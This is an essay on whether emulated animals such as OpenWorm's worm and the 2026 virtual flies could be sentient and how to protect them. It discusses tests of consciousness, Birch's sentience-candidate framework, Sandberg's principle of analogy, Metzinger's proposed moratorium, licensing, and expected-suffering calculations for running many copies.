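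Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by asking it about ghosts, body swaps and life after death. They assumed that these ideas come easily only to a conscious being. The machine must not have read about them beforehand. A worm can't take this test, and an emulated person couldn't take it fairly, because the original person had already heard of ghosts.

Birch worries about what he calls the gaming problem, in which a system shows the signs of sentience because it has learned to imitate them. Chatbots have this problem because they learn from human writing. An emulation built only from measurements of cells has nobody to imitate. If it started to tend a simulated wound and its builders had not aimed for that, the behavior would be good evidence that it worked as the animal does. The evidence would be much weaker if they had adjusted the synapses until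 the tending appeared. In either case, the evidence would be about how faithful the copy is and would not settle whether it feels anything.

### What could change people's minds

Better evidence might come from replacing part of the brain of someone who can report what it is like. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* imagines a person whose neurons are replaced while they are unconscious. It says that on waking they could not tell which kind of neurons they had, and concludes that they would feel the same. They could not tell if the substitutes were perfect, but it doesn't follow that they would feel the same, because they would say nothing had changed even if they no longer had any experiences.

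We would learn more from imperfect substitutes. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's visual cortex with chips that copied the neurons' electrical signals but left out their neuropeptides. The patient might catch a ball while insisting they saw nothing, as some people with damage to the visual cortex respond to objects they deny seeing. That would suggest that visual experience needs something the chips lacked. If the patient instead reported seeing normally, we could stop worrying that leaving out the peptides changes what people report.

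Experiments on drugs could test other biological details without any surgery. Imagine one drug that disrupts the energy supply of brain cells but leaves communication between brain regions intact, and another that does the opposite. If people reported experiences from their time under the first drug and none from their time under the second, it would look as though metabolism matters to experience mainly by keeping the signals going. That would count against Nick Lane's view that feeling depends on mitochondria, and to some extent against Seth's. (The result would not be decisive, because people might have had experiences under the second drug and forgotten them.)

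A person's report comes from neurons and muscles, so a biological detail can change the report only by changing what some neurons do, and a faithful emulation would have to include that effect. These experiments could therefore show how much detail an emulation needs, and could make some theories less plausible, but none of them could rule out a detail that affects experience without ever affecting what a person says or does. Someone who believes in such a detail has to explain why we should expect it to exist.

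Opinion will therefore probably change slowly. Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he gives no neuroscientific theory of consciousness more than a 50 per cent chance of being correct, and that all the current ones might soon be replaced. In his book he doubts that there will ever be a definitive test.

### Birch's argument about emulated animals

Birch thinks we should decide how to treat emulated animals without waiting for the right theory of consciousness. He imagines that OpenWorm had succeeded in the 2010s and that researchers had gone on to emulate flies, zebrafish and mice. Adult insects, fish and mice are sentience candidates, which means there is a realistic possibility that they are sentient. He argues that if a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of these animals showed the same behaviour that qualified the original, it would have to be a candidate too. This would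 apply whether it had a robot body or lived in a virtual environment.

Birch accepts that sentience might depend on events too small to matter for behaviour. But it might not, and anyone who treated the emulation as a toy would be betting that it does. Birch requires only a realistic possibility of sentience, so an opponent has to show that functionalism is too unlikely to take seriously, not just that it is probably false. None of the arguments against functionalism comes close to showing this.

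We have good reason to be less confident that an emulated mouse feels pain than that a living one does. Behaviour is only part of the reason for thinking that mice feel pain, because they also have brains much like ours and share ancestors with us, and a program doesn't. But this doesn't disqualify the emulation as a sentience candidate, because being a candidate does not require equal confidence. The emulation would also meet Birch's other condition, that we know enough to identify risks to its welfare, since we could use what harms a mouse as a guide to what might harm its copy.

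A faithful copy of the worm would not currently qualify as a sentience candidate. The living worm is only an investigation priority, and a copy could hardly have a stronger claim than the animal whose behaviour it reproduces. If biologists found that worms remember what lies at the end of two paths and compare the outcomes before choosing, the worm might become a sentience candidate, and a copy that did the same would have to become one too.

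The fruit fly shows what kind of evidence might lead people to take an animal's sentience more seriously. Birch told 80,000 Hours that he would once have dismissed the idea of sentience in such a small insect. He changed his mind partly because flies have two kinds of sleep, one of which somewhat resembles the sleep in which people dream. Another reason was an experiment that Michael Young's laboratory did during the pandemic, in which flies slept badly when they could see other flies through glass but could not interact with them. To be taken as seriously, an emulated fly would need to reproduce findings like these as well as walk convincingly.

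### The virtual flies of September 2026

None of the virtual flies of September 2026 came close to meeting this standard. Within weeks of Google and its partners releasing the male fly connectome, people had made hundreds of demonstrations. One fly appeared on the user's desktop, another played Super Mario 64, and Mineault describes others that ran Doom, controlled a robot or traded cryptocurrency.

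Mineault's explanation of how the demonstrations work is a strong reason to think they are not faithful copies. It is a slightly weaker reason to agree with him that they are not conscious, because an unfaithful model might still feel something, though not what a fly feels. But nobody has offered positive evidence that these models feel anything, and without it there is no more reason to protect them than to protect any other program of similar complexity.

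The writer and technologist Matt Webb agreed that the simulated fly was unlikely to be sentient, but still felt "moral queasiness" about it. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, explains that the connectome records the pattern of a creature that was once alive, and that he thinks there is a small chance that some future sentient software will descend from it. He also remarks that the fly has fewer rights over its connectome than Nintendo has over Mario.

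Webb is bothered by the lack of respect, but he does not want the experiments to stop. He eats meat, accepts animal testing and points out that scientists have bred and killed millions of living flies. He would like people to start practising respect before somebody uploads the connectome of a cat or a human baby. His claim is about people's habits, so it doesn't depend on whether the fly feels anything, but it is hard to test. People who crash a virtual fly into walls may later treat a conscious emulation just as carelessly, or they may have no trouble telling the two apart.

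### Assuming the most, licensing or a ban

Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals in *Ethics of brain emulations*. According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is that we should assume any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

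Sandberg told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the parts of the nervous system that produce pain. Painkillers would often be the better choice. For example, removing the worm's ASH neurons to spare it discomfort would also remove its ability to detect the ring of fructose, so a modeller could no longer study how it decides whether to cross.

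The rule is simple and needs no theory of consciousness, but it protects the copy only as well as people protect the original. Laboratories routinely freeze, dissect and discard living worms, so treating an emulated worm the same way would give it almost no protection. Birch makes this objection to Schneider's similar proposal to give AI systems that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. He points out that where the law does not protect laboratory rats, equal treatment would leave the AI unprotected as well.

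Sandberg's analogy also fits pain better than death. An animal's death is irreversible, but someone can stop an emulation and restart it later from a saved file, or restore it from a backup, losing only its latest memories. He accepts that such partial deaths do not seem as bad as real ones.

Birch would add rules designed for artificial systems. He proposes that companies should need a licence if they are trying to create artificial sentience candidates, or if their work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, they would have to sign up to a code of practice. His suggestions for the code include:

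- a written explanation of how the benefits of the work might outweigh its risks
- review of that explanation by an independent panel
- immediate publication of any behaviour that would be a sign of sentience in an animal
- openness about how many candidates the work produces, and of what kind

He models this on the British system for animal research, in which panel members protect companies' confidential information but companies cannot work entirely in secret. He also wants regulation to be developed ahead of the technology, and would ask assemblies of randomly chosen citizens to judge whether the measures are proportionate.

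The requirement to disclose numbers is especially useful for emulations because they are so easy to copy. But requiring companies to hold licences would not have reached most of the people who worked on the virtual flies, who needed only a free download and a computer. If faithful emulations ever became as easy to share, regulators would probably have to control the files as well as license companies.

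Enforcing protections for emulations would be another problem. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that emulations would be extremely vulnerable, since anyone with access to their computer could alter, copy or erase them. He doubts that existing institutions would protect them well. The main animal welfare law in the United States excludes rats and mice, the animals that researchers use most, and there is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. An emulated mouse could not earn money to pay for protection, as an emulated person might, so Chomanski suggests allowing other people to sue on its behalf and keep some of the damages. He admits that this would give them a financial interest in finding abused emulations, and even in the abuse itself.

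In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons, and that artificial suffering could increase it enormously and irreversibly. We have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk. He would fund research to reduce this ignorance, and would lift the moratorium early or extend it depending on the results. He also notes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

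It is unclear how the ban would apply to a worm. Metzinger thinks that a creature can suffer only if it has a conscious model of itself, because suffering has to feel like one's own. A worm may well lack such a model, in which case its copy could not suffer even if it were conscious. The ban would still cover a conscious copy, since it applies to every kind of artificial experience. But it would bind only people who knew they were taking the risk. A functionalist working on OpenWorm might break it, while a colleague writing the same code who thought that software could never feel anything would not. Birch compares the colleague to a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely.

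Birch considers a more clearly defined moratorium that would ban, among other things, neuron-by-neuron emulation of any animal that is already a sentience candidate. It would allow emulations of worms but not flies. He thinks a moratorium deserves discussion and might be the safest option, but he prefers codes of practice because a ban would give up benefits. His preference seems right for worms, because a ban would stop the research most likely to show how much detail a copy needs, in order to prevent a harm that may well be impossible.

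### Replacing living animals with copies

The most obvious benefit of emulating animals would be fewer experiments on living ones. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, calls a perfect emulation "the ideal lab animal". An experimenter could also record everything inside the emulation and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point. But building one would take many living animals, as shown by Haspel and colleagues' plan to measure the worm's neurons.

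The danger is that people might run far more experiments on copies than they ever did on animals, because copies cost so little. A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let $w$ now be the probability that worms can suffer, which is lower than the probability that they are conscious, and let $k$ be the probability that a faithful copy would keep this capacity. Suppose that a painful experiment needs $M$ living worms or $N$ copies, and that it would hurt each of them equally for the same length of time. The expected number of sufferers is $wM$ with living worms and $wkN$ with copies, so switching to copies reduces expected suffering if

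$$wkN < wM, \qquad\text{or}\qquad N < \frac{M}{k}.$$

The probability that worms can suffer cancels out. Someone who sets $k$ at 50 per cent should prefer using up to 20,000 copies to using 10,000 living worms. With $k$ at 1 per cent, they should prefer up to a million copies. Replacing animals is therefore a clear gain if the number of experiments stays about the same, and becomes a loss only if easy copying multiplies that number by more than $1/k$.

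The value of $w$ does matter when running the copies would not spare any living worms from harm and we only want to know how bad it would be to run them. The expected number of copies that suffer is then $wkN$. The probabilities below are for illustration only.

| View | $w$ | $k$ | Expected sufferers among 100 copies | Among 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts both that worms suffer and that software can | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 100 |
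| Doubts mainly that software can suffer | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Doubts only that worms suffer | 1% | 100% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Thinks worms might suffer and is undecided about copies | 10% | 50% | 5 | 50,000 |

With a million copies, even the person in the top row expects 100 sufferers on average. This average is misleading because the copies share a design, so either all of them can suffer or none can. The person believes there is a 99.99 per cent chance of no suffering and a 0.01 per cent chance of a million sufferers.

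The results also depend on whether identical copies count separately. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether it would be better to emulate a million different people, or one person, Alice, living the same good life a million times. He finds it hard to reject the intuition that the million Alices would be worth less, and considers the stronger view that every Alice after the first adds nothing. If so, copies that differ only by a brief glitch should add almost nothing either. He wonders whether the lives of different worker ants, or of different flatworms, are distinct enough to avoid the same conclusion.

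If identical copies of a worm count only once, the undecided person in the bottom row should expect 0.05 sufferers instead of 50,000. Kent points out that if only information processing matters to consciousness, the number of machines doing it may not affect the experience. Functionalists, who have the most reason to worry about each copy, therefore also have the best reason to count identical copies once. But Kent's example concerns happy lives, and the idea is harder to accept for pain. An experimenter could hardly excuse repeating a painful test by saying that the same animal had already gone through the same thing. In practice, experimenters would usually vary the conditions, so the copies would not all be identical.

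### The objection to tiny probabilities

Multiplying in this way can make almost any worry outweigh every other. Suppose there is one chance in a billion that a very crude worm model can suffer, and somebody runs a trillion of them. The expected number of sufferers is 1,000, so by this calculation, stopping the program would do more good than saving 900 mice from certain pain. But nobody has any evidence that the chance is one in a billion rather than one in a trillion, which would reduce the expected number to 1. One can just as easily imagine a tiny chance that the models enjoy being run and would lose something if they were stopped.

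Birch considers precautions only if there is enough evidence to make sentience a realistic possibility. He gave 80,000 Hours an example to explain why. Suppose someone says that we must never use antibacterial soap on a Tuesday, because it causes the bacteria unbearable pain, but that Wednesdays are fine. We can't prove that bacteria feel nothing on Tuesdays, but the advice is unreasonable because the person giving it has no positive evidence for it.

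Such a threshold stops invented probabilities from dominating decisions, but it ignores how many copies are run when the probability of consciousness is below it. A faithful worm emulation would fall just short, so one copy and a trillion would be treated alike, which can't be quite right. The worm's responses to harm are real evidence, unlike the claim about soap, even if nobody can say whether they justify a probability of 1 per cent or 10 per cent. It would be sensible to let people run a few copies freely, but to require much better evidence about worms before anyone runs a trillion copies in painful conditions.
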